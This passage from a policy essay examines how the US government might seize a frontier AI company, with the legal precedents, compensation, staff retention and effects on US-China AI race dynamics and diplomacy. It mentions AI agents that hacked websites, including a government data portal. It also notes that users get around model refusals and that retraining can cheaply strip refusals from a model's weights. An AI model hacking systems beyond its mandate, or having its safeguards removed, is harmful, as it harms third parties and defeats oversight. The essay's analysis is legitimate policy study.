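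Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- **Congress has approved the action.** The president's power is then at its greatest. A rated order for an AI company's existing model would fall here.
- **Congress has been silent.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events as much as on legal theory.
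- **Congress has opposed the action.** The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure here, because Congress had passed laws on when the government could seize property and Truman had not followed them.

An AI company would argue that seizing it belongs in the third category, since Congress let the DPA's requisition power expire. The government could reply that a decision made in 1953 is no evidence of what Congress wants done with AI, which would put the seizure in the second category. The company seems to have the better argument, but judges often defer more to presidents in a foreign crisis. In 1981, for example, the Supreme Court upheld the orders that ended the Iran hostage crisis, partly because Congress had long accepted similar agreements.

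### Emergency powers and older seizure laws

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives a president broad control over foreign property after he declares an emergency over a foreign threat. He can freeze the property and, during armed hostilities, confiscate it from foreigners who took part in an attack on the United States. The Act gives him no general power to take an American company. Government lawyers might argue that it covers an AI company with foreign shareholders, because it applies to property in which a foreigner has "any interest". That would be a bold reading, and the Supreme Court rejected another bold reading of the Act when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

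Two lesser-known laws would help the government more. One lets it take possession of a plant, in war or when war is imminent, if the owner refuses to fill orders for necessary military supplies. The other, a similar provision in the Selective Service Act of 1948, doesn't require a war but applies only to goods that Congress has authorised for the armed forces or the nuclear programme. When the DPA lapsed before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used these laws to keep giving military orders priority.

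Congress wrote both laws with factories in mind. A judge would have to decide whether an AI company that rents its computers has a "plant", and whether a model counts as a supply or an article. A third law, the Communications Act of 1934, lets a president take control of facilities for "wire communication" when there is a threat of war. That could cover data centres, which send their output over wires, but a court might hesitate to accept a reading that would also cover nearly every modern business.

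### Compensation and a new statute

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. This usually means the market price or, for a temporary takeover, a fair rent. The government may also owe money if the business loses customers. After the Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the owner could claim for lost trade as well as for the use of the building and machines. The Court has also treated trade secrets as property, so an AI company could probably demand payment for its training methods.

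If a seized company were worth $1 trillion and a fair rent were 8% a year, the government would owe its owners about $1.5 billion a week. The Pentagon's entire Defense Production Act budget request for 2027, $30.4 billion, would cover less than five months. The owners might have to wait years for a court to settle the amount. Judges generally ignore any fall in price caused by the planned taking itself, but that would be hard to separate from a fall caused by a war scare.

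Paying compensation wouldn't make an unauthorised seizure lawful, but a new statute could authorise one and so put the president in Jackson's first category. Congress could let him take over a company whose model was irreplaceable in an emergency, subject to a quick court review and a fixed end date. Congress can act fast when frightened, as it did in 2008, when it approved a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's request.

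The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further and gave the government ownership of nearly all the facilities that produced material for nuclear weapons. But the government had built most of these facilities itself, so it had little to take from private owners. With AI, it would be taking control of some of the country's most valuable companies.

Even Congress could not force the researchers to work for the government, except by drafting them into the military, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour. In 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt asked for a national service law that would have assigned adults to essential civilian jobs, but Congress never passed one.

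### Earlier American takeovers

Governments have usually kept the staff of the companies they took over, and often most of the managers too.

| Takeover | What the government took | What happened to managers and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917–1920 | Operation of most of the network, while shareholders kept ownership | Federal officials took charge but kept many managers, and most staff stayed |
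| North American Aviation, 1941 | An aircraft factory in California, for about three weeks | Managers stayed, and strikers returned to work under Army guard |
| Montgomery Ward, 1944–1945 | Stores and warehouses in several cities | Soldiers carried out the chairman, and some executives resisted, but most staff stayed |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Control of both mortgage companies and the right to buy 79.9% of each | The regulator replaced both chief executives, and most staff stayed |
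| AIG, 2008 | 79.9% of the insurer, in return for an $85 billion loan | The government replaced the chief executive, and most staff stayed |

The railways are the largest example. President Woodrow Wilson took them over under a 1916 law that let him take control of transport in wartime, and Congress then guaranteed the railway companies their average profits from the previous three years. Railway workers had little reason to leave, because they got higher wages and the government now ran most of the other railways they could have worked for. Many of the wartime plant seizures ended or prevented strikes, so workers often returned to their jobs on better terms.

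Sewell Avery, the chairman of Montgomery Ward, a chain of shops and mail-order warehouses, refused to follow a government order on union rights. When the Army took over, his executives' resistance made the business harder to run, even though shopkeeping was far easier to learn than training an AI model.

AIG is a closer match, because few people understood the trades that had nearly bankrupted it. In March 2009, when taxpayers owned most of the company, it paid $165 million in bonuses to keep staff in the unit that had made those trades. The public was furious, and some employees resigned or gave the money back. A government trying to keep AI researchers might have to offer far more, and defend the payments to voters whose jobs AI was threatening.

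AIG's shareholders later sued. A judge ruled in 2015 that the government had no legal right to demand the shares, but awarded no damages because the company would have gone bankrupt without the bailout. Two years later an appeals court threw out the case, ruling that the shareholders had no right to bring it. An AI company that needed a bailout might likewise give up control for much less than the government would owe a healthy one after seizing it.

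### What the government would get

| What officials want | How they could get it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the existing model | A rated order under the DPA | The model may refuse some tasks |
| The model's weights | An allocation order, which is untested, or a lawful seizure | The model soon becomes outdated |
| Computing power | Rated orders to cloud providers | Other customers lose capacity |
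| Code and training data | The same as for the weights | They work best with the company's own systems |
| Staff knowledge | Pay and persuasion | People can resign |

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the essayist jhallard considers the last row decisive. He worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, and says such companies have no reliable recipe for a leading model. Researchers have to judge which experimental results to trust and work out why a promising training run went wrong. Much of this knowledge is unwritten and spread among specialists who work well together. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich.

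To show how coercion might harm a company, jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual because people stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within about a month, and the resulting reorganisations slow everyone else down. Investors then become nervous, which makes it hard for the company to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government bails it out in exchange for board seats and more classified work, and ends up controlling a company that is no longer among the leaders.

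The best evidence for jhallard's view comes from OpenAI, where more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened in November 2023 to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. The board reinstated him, but Microsoft had offered the employees jobs. Employees of a seized company might have fewer places to go, especially if competitors were afraid of annoying the government.

The financial part of jhallard's story looks weaker now that Anthropic has listed its shares despite its fight with the Pentagon. This is only a partial test, because the government never forced Anthropic to retrain a model, which is what starts the company's decline in the story.

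His story also understates the value of the weights. Researchers have removed refusals from downloadable models with fairly small amounts of extra training. A government that had a model's weights could ask a more willing company to do the same, although the new team would have to learn an unfamiliar system and might damage some of the model's abilities. Competitors would probably overtake the model within a few months, but that would matter little to a general who needed it for a six-week crisis.

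It would matter much more in a long race. If a takeover halved a leading company's rate of progress while Chinese developers kept up theirs, the company would lose half a month of its six-and-a-half-month lead every month, and Chinese developers would catch up in just over a year. The United States would keep its lead if other American companies continued at full speed, so taking over one company is much less dangerous to the country than taking over all of them.

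The strongest argument against jhallard's conclusion is one he raises himself and credits to Herbie Bradley. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and each success makes them depend on fewer people. He contrasts a company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated work. The second would be much more like an ordinary defence contractor, which the government knows how to manage. Officials who waited might therefore get a more useful company with less resistance. But nobody knows whether the last few dozen experts will ever become replaceable.

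Aschenbrenner would object that most researchers might cooperate willingly once they saw the danger. Many scientists did join the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, but they chose to join a new project, whereas AI researchers would be working for a company that soldiers had taken over.

Full compensation could encourage researchers to leave. Many own shares in their companies, and buying those shares at the market price would remove one of their main financial reasons to stay. The government could offer new bonuses spread over several years, but someone who has just received $20 million may not need to keep working.

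Beijing would face fewer legal obstacles. China's constitution lets the state take private property in the public interest if it pays compensation. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency and require most working-age adults to perform defence service. The state could therefore order researchers to come to work, but it would have the same trouble getting their best efforts as it would with captured TSMC engineers.

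### One company in a Taiwan crisis

Suppose China imposes a quarantine on Taiwan in 2027. One American company's model is far better than its competitors' at finding flaws in military networks. The company lets the Pentagon use the model for defence but refuses to train a version for attacking Chinese systems.

On the first day, the president declares a national emergency and the Pentagon places a rated order for the existing model, assuming Congress has kept the DPA in force. Deliberately disobeying such an order is a crime, so the company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, as Rozenshtein expects. At first, the judge would be unlikely to stop the government from using the existing model, though the contract's limits might be harder to settle.

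On the second day, officials order the company to train the new version. The company's legal case is strongest against this order, and a judge might block it within days. The president doesn't want to wait, so on the fourth day he signs an order seizing the company, citing his powers as commander-in-chief and the law on seizing plants when war is imminent. Officials ask the chief executive to stay on as the government's manager, as Truman did with the presidents of the steel companies. They also tell the cloud providers to preserve every copy of the weights.

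The company's lawyers would go to court the night of the seizure. In 1952 a judge refused to stop Truman's seizure of the steel mills the day after it began. Another judge ruled against Truman three weeks later, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills while the case went to the Supreme Court. The steel companies won there, eight weeks after the seizure. An AI company could also win and still be under government control for the entire crisis. Unlike the steel companies, it could argue that the judge should keep officials away from its model's weights until the case is over, because copying them would be harder to undo than seizing a mill.

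Judges would probably accept the president's view that war was imminent, but they might doubt that an old law about industrial plants covers an AI company. The government would most likely lose in the end unless Congress passed a new statute first. This is uncertain because no court has decided a similar case about software.

Some employees would refuse to work on the new version, while others would help because they wanted to protect Taiwan or American troops. Officials would probably require security clearances, which could exclude many foreign researchers at once. Even a modest number of departures could be serious. Suppose training depends on 20 specialised systems, each of which only two people fully understand, and each person has a 20% chance of leaving. The chance that at least one system loses both of its experts is about 56%. If three people understood each system, the chance of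 losing all three would be about 15%. The risk would be higher if close colleagues left together.

The company would also depend on cloud providers that the government had not seized. Their contracts might let them withdraw if control of the company changed. Officials could get around this with rated orders to the providers, and the DPA protects companies that obey such orders from claims for damages. But moving thousands of chips to the new project could slow services that hospitals and banks use. Some of the company's computing power might also be in other countries, whose governments could object to its use in an American cyberattack on China. If commercial customers left, someone would have to pay the staff and the computing bills.

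By the end of the week, the government would probably have the existing model running on extra computing power, but it could have achieved that through the first day's orders. The new version might take weeks or months even if most of the staff cooperated. Seizing the company would therefore help only in a long crisis, unless AI had by then automated most of the training work. In that case, officials could manage with far fewer of the company's researchers and might have a new version before the courts ruled.

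## Whether state control would provoke a rival, and how restraint could be made credible

A president who took control of America's AI companies to beat China would also have to consider how China would react. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for a state to race to superintelligence are equally good reasons for a rival to stop it.

### The Manhattan Trap

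People who want such a race usually assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. If both are true, Chinese leaders would see an American project as a threat to China's existence and might risk a limited war to stop it.

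Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but the construction, electricity use and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back from war because it had a good chance of winning the race. That would require a very close race, in which neither country could slow down to make its AI safer without falling behind.

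Better security wouldn't solve the problem. Racing gains the United States little if Chinese spies can steal American models, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack. Strict security would also concentrate the project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy.

Even if the United States won the AI race without a war, there would be two other dangers. AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive advantage, so researchers would have little time to work out how to control it. The few people who did control it would also have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and American voters as over China.

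This is a strong argument against anyone who accepts both assumptions, as Aschenbrenner does. It is less useful for predicting what China would do, because either assumption could be false. If superintelligence couldn't protect the United States from Chinese nuclear weapons, China would have less to fear. The United States would also have less to gain from racing, though its leaders might not know that.

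Katzke and Futerman also dismiss the first way out too quickly. Washington might race because it wrongly believed China was racing, or because it expected China to start later. Beijing currently seems more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in reaching superintelligence, so an American project could be well under way before Chinese leaders took the idea seriously, and the project itself might persuade them to.

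The argument also assumes that Chinese leaders would believe a limited attack would work and stay limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries losing an AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But a war game is weak evidence of how leaders would act if they had to consider nuclear retaliation.

### Whether ownership matters

Nearly all of this argument applies to a private company as well as to a state project. Superintelligence built by OpenAI would also frighten Beijing if Washington could use it. State control would add to the danger only if it made the technology arrive sooner or made the American government's intentions look worse.

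State control could well provoke a rival, because pooling the industry's computing power would allow larger training runs sooner and leave China less time to catch up or respond.

The effect on how China sees American intentions is harder to judge, because Chinese officials may already assume that the companies work for the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. The writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, even though DeepMind is based in London and AlphaGo had no military purpose. Private ownership is therefore unlikely to reassure them about a model that can break into computer networks. Still, military researchers have a professional interest in finding threats, and China's political leaders may be less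 suspicious.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington wants to use AI to dominate China. If it thinks a government with that aim is three times as likely to set up a state project as one without it, news of a project should raise its estimate to about 43%. But if Beijing already sees the companies as part of the state, it might think the aim makes a project only 1.2 times as likely. The news would then raise its estimate to just 23%. So the AlphaGo evidence suggests that nationalization would alarm China less than one might expect, but also that keeping the companies private would do little to reassure it.

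A state project might even make an attack less likely. Washington can't credibly promise to pause AI development unless it can make the companies pause, and Chinese negotiators would find it easier to deal with one project than with several competing firms. Washington could also publish the project's purpose and limits, whereas Beijing has to guess what a private company will do with its best model and whether the Pentagon will get it.

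Katzke and Futerman provide some support for this view, although they oppose a race. They draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to confirm a country is keeping its promise may also reveal secrets that would help a rival attack it. The problem is smaller when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and when the rest of the economy doesn't depend on it.

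Ordinary AI fails both tests, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need the largest data centres and its builders could keep these separate from the computers that run military AI. They warn that inspections would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many small sites or to train with far fewer chips. Private companies already make inspection harder by using the same chips for research and for serving customers.

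However, making a project easy to inspect also makes it easier to bomb. Announcing such a project before the United States had an agreement with China would give Chinese planners a target and a deadline. The announcement would also provide the clear red line that critics say MAIM's threats of sabotage lack. A state project would therefore be much safer if the agreement came first.

Washington could also get most of the negotiating advantages of state control without building AI itself. To keep a promise to pause, it needs the power to stop companies, and it has already used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline. Pooling the companies' chips and researchers would speed up development, which a rival would fear most. Licensing large training runs would probably alarm China less than a single national project would, and would still give American diplomats something to offer.

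### When each country would choose to race

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, uses a simple model to show when two governments could agree to be careful. Each country chooses either a careful pace or a faster one that neglects safety, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first. The winner gets a benefit A, and the loser gets a smaller benefit B from adopting the technology later. If either country hurries, both suffer a harm c, which represents dangers such as war, misuse or losing control of the AI. A careful country facing a fast one still has a chance x of winning, which is below one half.

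Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 25%. If both countries are careful, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 6. If only one hurries, its expected payoff is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, minus the shared cost. The table gives the results for a low and a higher shared cost.

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 each | 6 each |
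| Only one hurries | 7 for the fast country, 3 for the careful one | 5 for the fast country, 1 for the careful one |
| Both hurry | 5 each | 3 each |

With a shared cost of 1, each country does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. So both hurry and get 5, although they would have got 6 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides acting sensibly on their own end up worse off than if they had cooperated. With a cost of 3, a country that expects its rival to be careful should be careful too, because it gets 6 instead of 5. But if it expects its rival to hurry, it should still hurry, because it gets 3 instead of 1.

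In general, racing is each country's best choice when the gain from hurrying, (0.5 − x) × (A − B), is greater than the shared cost, c. Here the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so a careful agreement can last only if the shared cost is above 2.

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence belongs in the second column, because both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race. They call this a trust dilemma, and conclude that even very imperfect inspections could make cooperation possible. Whether they are right depends on how large the shared danger is. In the RAND model, a country should be careful only if the chance that its rival is also being careful exceeds the gain from hurrying divided by the shared cost. If the gain is 2 and the cost is 3, the country needs to be 67% sure of its rival, but if the cost rises to 10, it needs to be only 20% sure.

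A decisive advantage for the winner would make cooperation harder as well as more valuable. Abraham and colleagues assume that the loser still benefits, which makes sense for a technology that spreads but not for one that lets the winner dictate terms. If losing were worth −10 instead of 2, the gain from hurrying would rise from 2 to 5, and even a shared loss of 3 would no longer prevent a race. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the dangers of war and of losing control would also be much greater in that case, but nobody knows whether they would grow more than the gain from hurrying.

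They give their own example, in which racing is the sensible choice. The American officials in it think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster. They also think that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, with results just as bad for the United States, so they would build it. But if inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, they would hold back, even though the inspections would still miss some cheating.

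State control could affect these numbers in both directions. In the RAND model, governments decide how fast AI development goes, which is only partly true in the United States. More control over the companies would let a government choose to be careful, but pooling their work in one project would also make hurrying more effective. If pooling cut the careful country's chance of winning from 25% to 10%, the gain from hurrying would be 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. That is more than the higher shared cost in the table, so an agreement that would have lasted between two countries with private companies could collapse.

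Agreements also get harder to keep as AGI gets closer. In a version of the model with many rounds, AGI might arrive in any of them, and until then both countries earn ordinary profits from AI. In the low-cost case, hurrying alone is worth 1 more than mutual care if AGI arrives. To keep a country from cheating, careful development then has to earn only 0.11 more per round than hurrying if the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, but 1 more if the chance is 50%. An agreement signed while AGI seemed distant might therefore fail when it mattered most, unless both countries had become more worried about the shared dangers.

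The threat of losing future profits can also keep countries to the agreement if cheating would end it for good. But this works only if each can detect the other's cheating and AGI is far enough away for future profits to matter.

The model leaves out attacks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage and reaches a more pessimistic result. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in a single round both countries sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues found that repetition can help. The two RAND papers may differ on this because Root's players can damage each other's projects as well as speed up their own. Both papers find that cooperation becomes possible if the shared risks are large enough. The beliefs of both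 countries' leaders about those risks therefore matter at least as much as who owns the companies.

### How a leading country could show restraint

The United States might also try to make its lead less frightening. Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made that easy. A promise of restraint has to hold through both a huge shift in power and changes of leader. Because of the shift in power alone, most of the ways states usually show good faith would not work.

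Governments often make a promise believable by ensuring that breaking it would hurt them. Breaking a public promise, for instance, damages a leader's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained from it, and other countries couldn't do much to punish a state that dominated them.

Simply spending money to show good intentions wouldn't work either. An America that planned to dominate China would be even more willing to pay to avoid an attack than a peaceful one, because it would have more to gain from being left alone until its AI was ready. China would therefore learn nothing from the payment. Nor would it learn anything from continuing expenses that the United States would have to pay however it behaved.

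A deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its promise is more useful, since it would hurt only a government that cheated. Patell and Guest discuss escrow, in which a third party holds the assets. A $1 trillion deposit is roughly 3% of the American economy today, but it would be only 0.3%, and so a weaker deterrent, if AI made the economy ten times larger. The United States could also wait until it got its money back and then attack.

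They suggest instead that the United States put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for as long as it keeps its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive America might try to capture them before the host could act, but it would then have to attack the host and its main target at the same time. The idea is clever, but no American government is likely to accept it soon, and few countries would want to be the host.

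The most reassuring option would be to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, American AI systems might be unable to design certain weapons, or might refuse every request to help attack another country. They also mention weapons that could fire only in response to aggression.

Such a guarantee would be hard to make work, and it would be hard to prove that it did. Users often find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain it. China would need to know that the United States had no secret models, which might require tracking most of the computing power in the country. Even a model that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that people then used to build them, or help create a more dangerous successor.

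Patell and Guest also propose more modest steps that don't need new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, whereas an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

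The Pentagon could also promise not to use its most secretive reporting rules for weapons developed with AI. Under those rules the defence secretary can limit information about a secret programme to a few people on the congressional defence and intelligence committees. But any new rule for AI weapons, though meant to reassure China, might alarm it by suggesting that such weapons were close.

Greater state control would make it easier for a government to order some of these steps, but harder for a rival to believe it would stick to them. A government that ran the leading AI project could tell it to respect sovereignty and then secretly reverse the instruction. An independent company that can refuse is some protection against that. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" weakens this protection. The protection is limited for China anyway, because Anthropic's two limits on military use would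 still allow many kinds of attack.

Despite these problems, small steps might be enough, because China is unlikely to be certain that it faces domination. Patell and Guest add that China might expect any American advantage to be temporary. The United States would then have to make its promise believable only until China caught up, which is much easier than making it believable for ever.

### Making an attack unnecessary and unrewarding

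In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM, called Resilient Equilibrium, that combines restraint with protection. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind and, most importantly, make its data centres, infrastructure and society harder to disable.

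Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because it relies on threats to strike first rather than on the ability to retaliate. It could leave both governments increasingly suspicious of each other. His plan is meant to restore the older kind of stability by ensuring that a country could absorb an AI-enabled attack and still respond.

The plan relies on AI progress being gradual and uneven. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from many small steps, with different abilities arriving at different times. If so, no single breakthrough would let one country disarm the other, and the more pressing dangers would be AI systems that slipped out of control or terrorists with AI-designed diseases. The plan's promises not to attack would be much less convincing during an intelligence explosion, because a country that suddenly fell behind would have a strong reason to break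 them.

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy also relies on resilience, but they intend it to work however AI develops. The two approaches complement each other, since making Mazarr's promises would require little sacrifice and Rideout would give the United States some protection if China broke them.

Neither plan fully deals with a rival's fear of being dominated. If American data centres became impossible to attack, China would lose a way to stop a project it considered a threat to its survival. It might accept that if it had also protected its own nuclear forces and networks, and kept its AI industry close behind. American resilience would therefore do more for peace if China became more resilient too. This conflicts with Washington's effort to slow Chinese AI through export controls.

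### The US-China dialogue and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, though mainly about dangers they share. At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms. The next exchange is due in November.

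Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said early that month that he expected the countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wants each government to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. It is also unclear what counts as an incident. A definition that included stolen models would be hard to use, because a government is unlikely to report thefts by its own spies.

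The channel would be most useful for accidents. OpenAI admitted this year that its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked how Washington could convince Beijing that a similar hack of Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. State control would make this harder, because American officials could no longer blame a private company and an accident would look much more like an act of war.

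Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This sounds broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi in more general terms, as wanting the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, which doesn't commit China's armed forces to anything.

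The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that neither government announced a major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued its new rules on remote access to chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and Bessent said after the meeting that Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips.

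Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is willing to talk partly because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If Chan is right, a shrinking US lead over China might make Trump less willing. Chan also considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Kreps and colleagues doubt that traditional arms control suits AGI.

The commitments announced so far could prevent a misunderstanding, but they don't address the fear that one country will gain a decisive lead. The planned exchange of testing methods might eventually help address it. Inspectors couldn't check a limit on dangerous models unless both governments agreed on how to recognise such models, and shared tests would be a first step towards that agreement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on January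 10, 2027.
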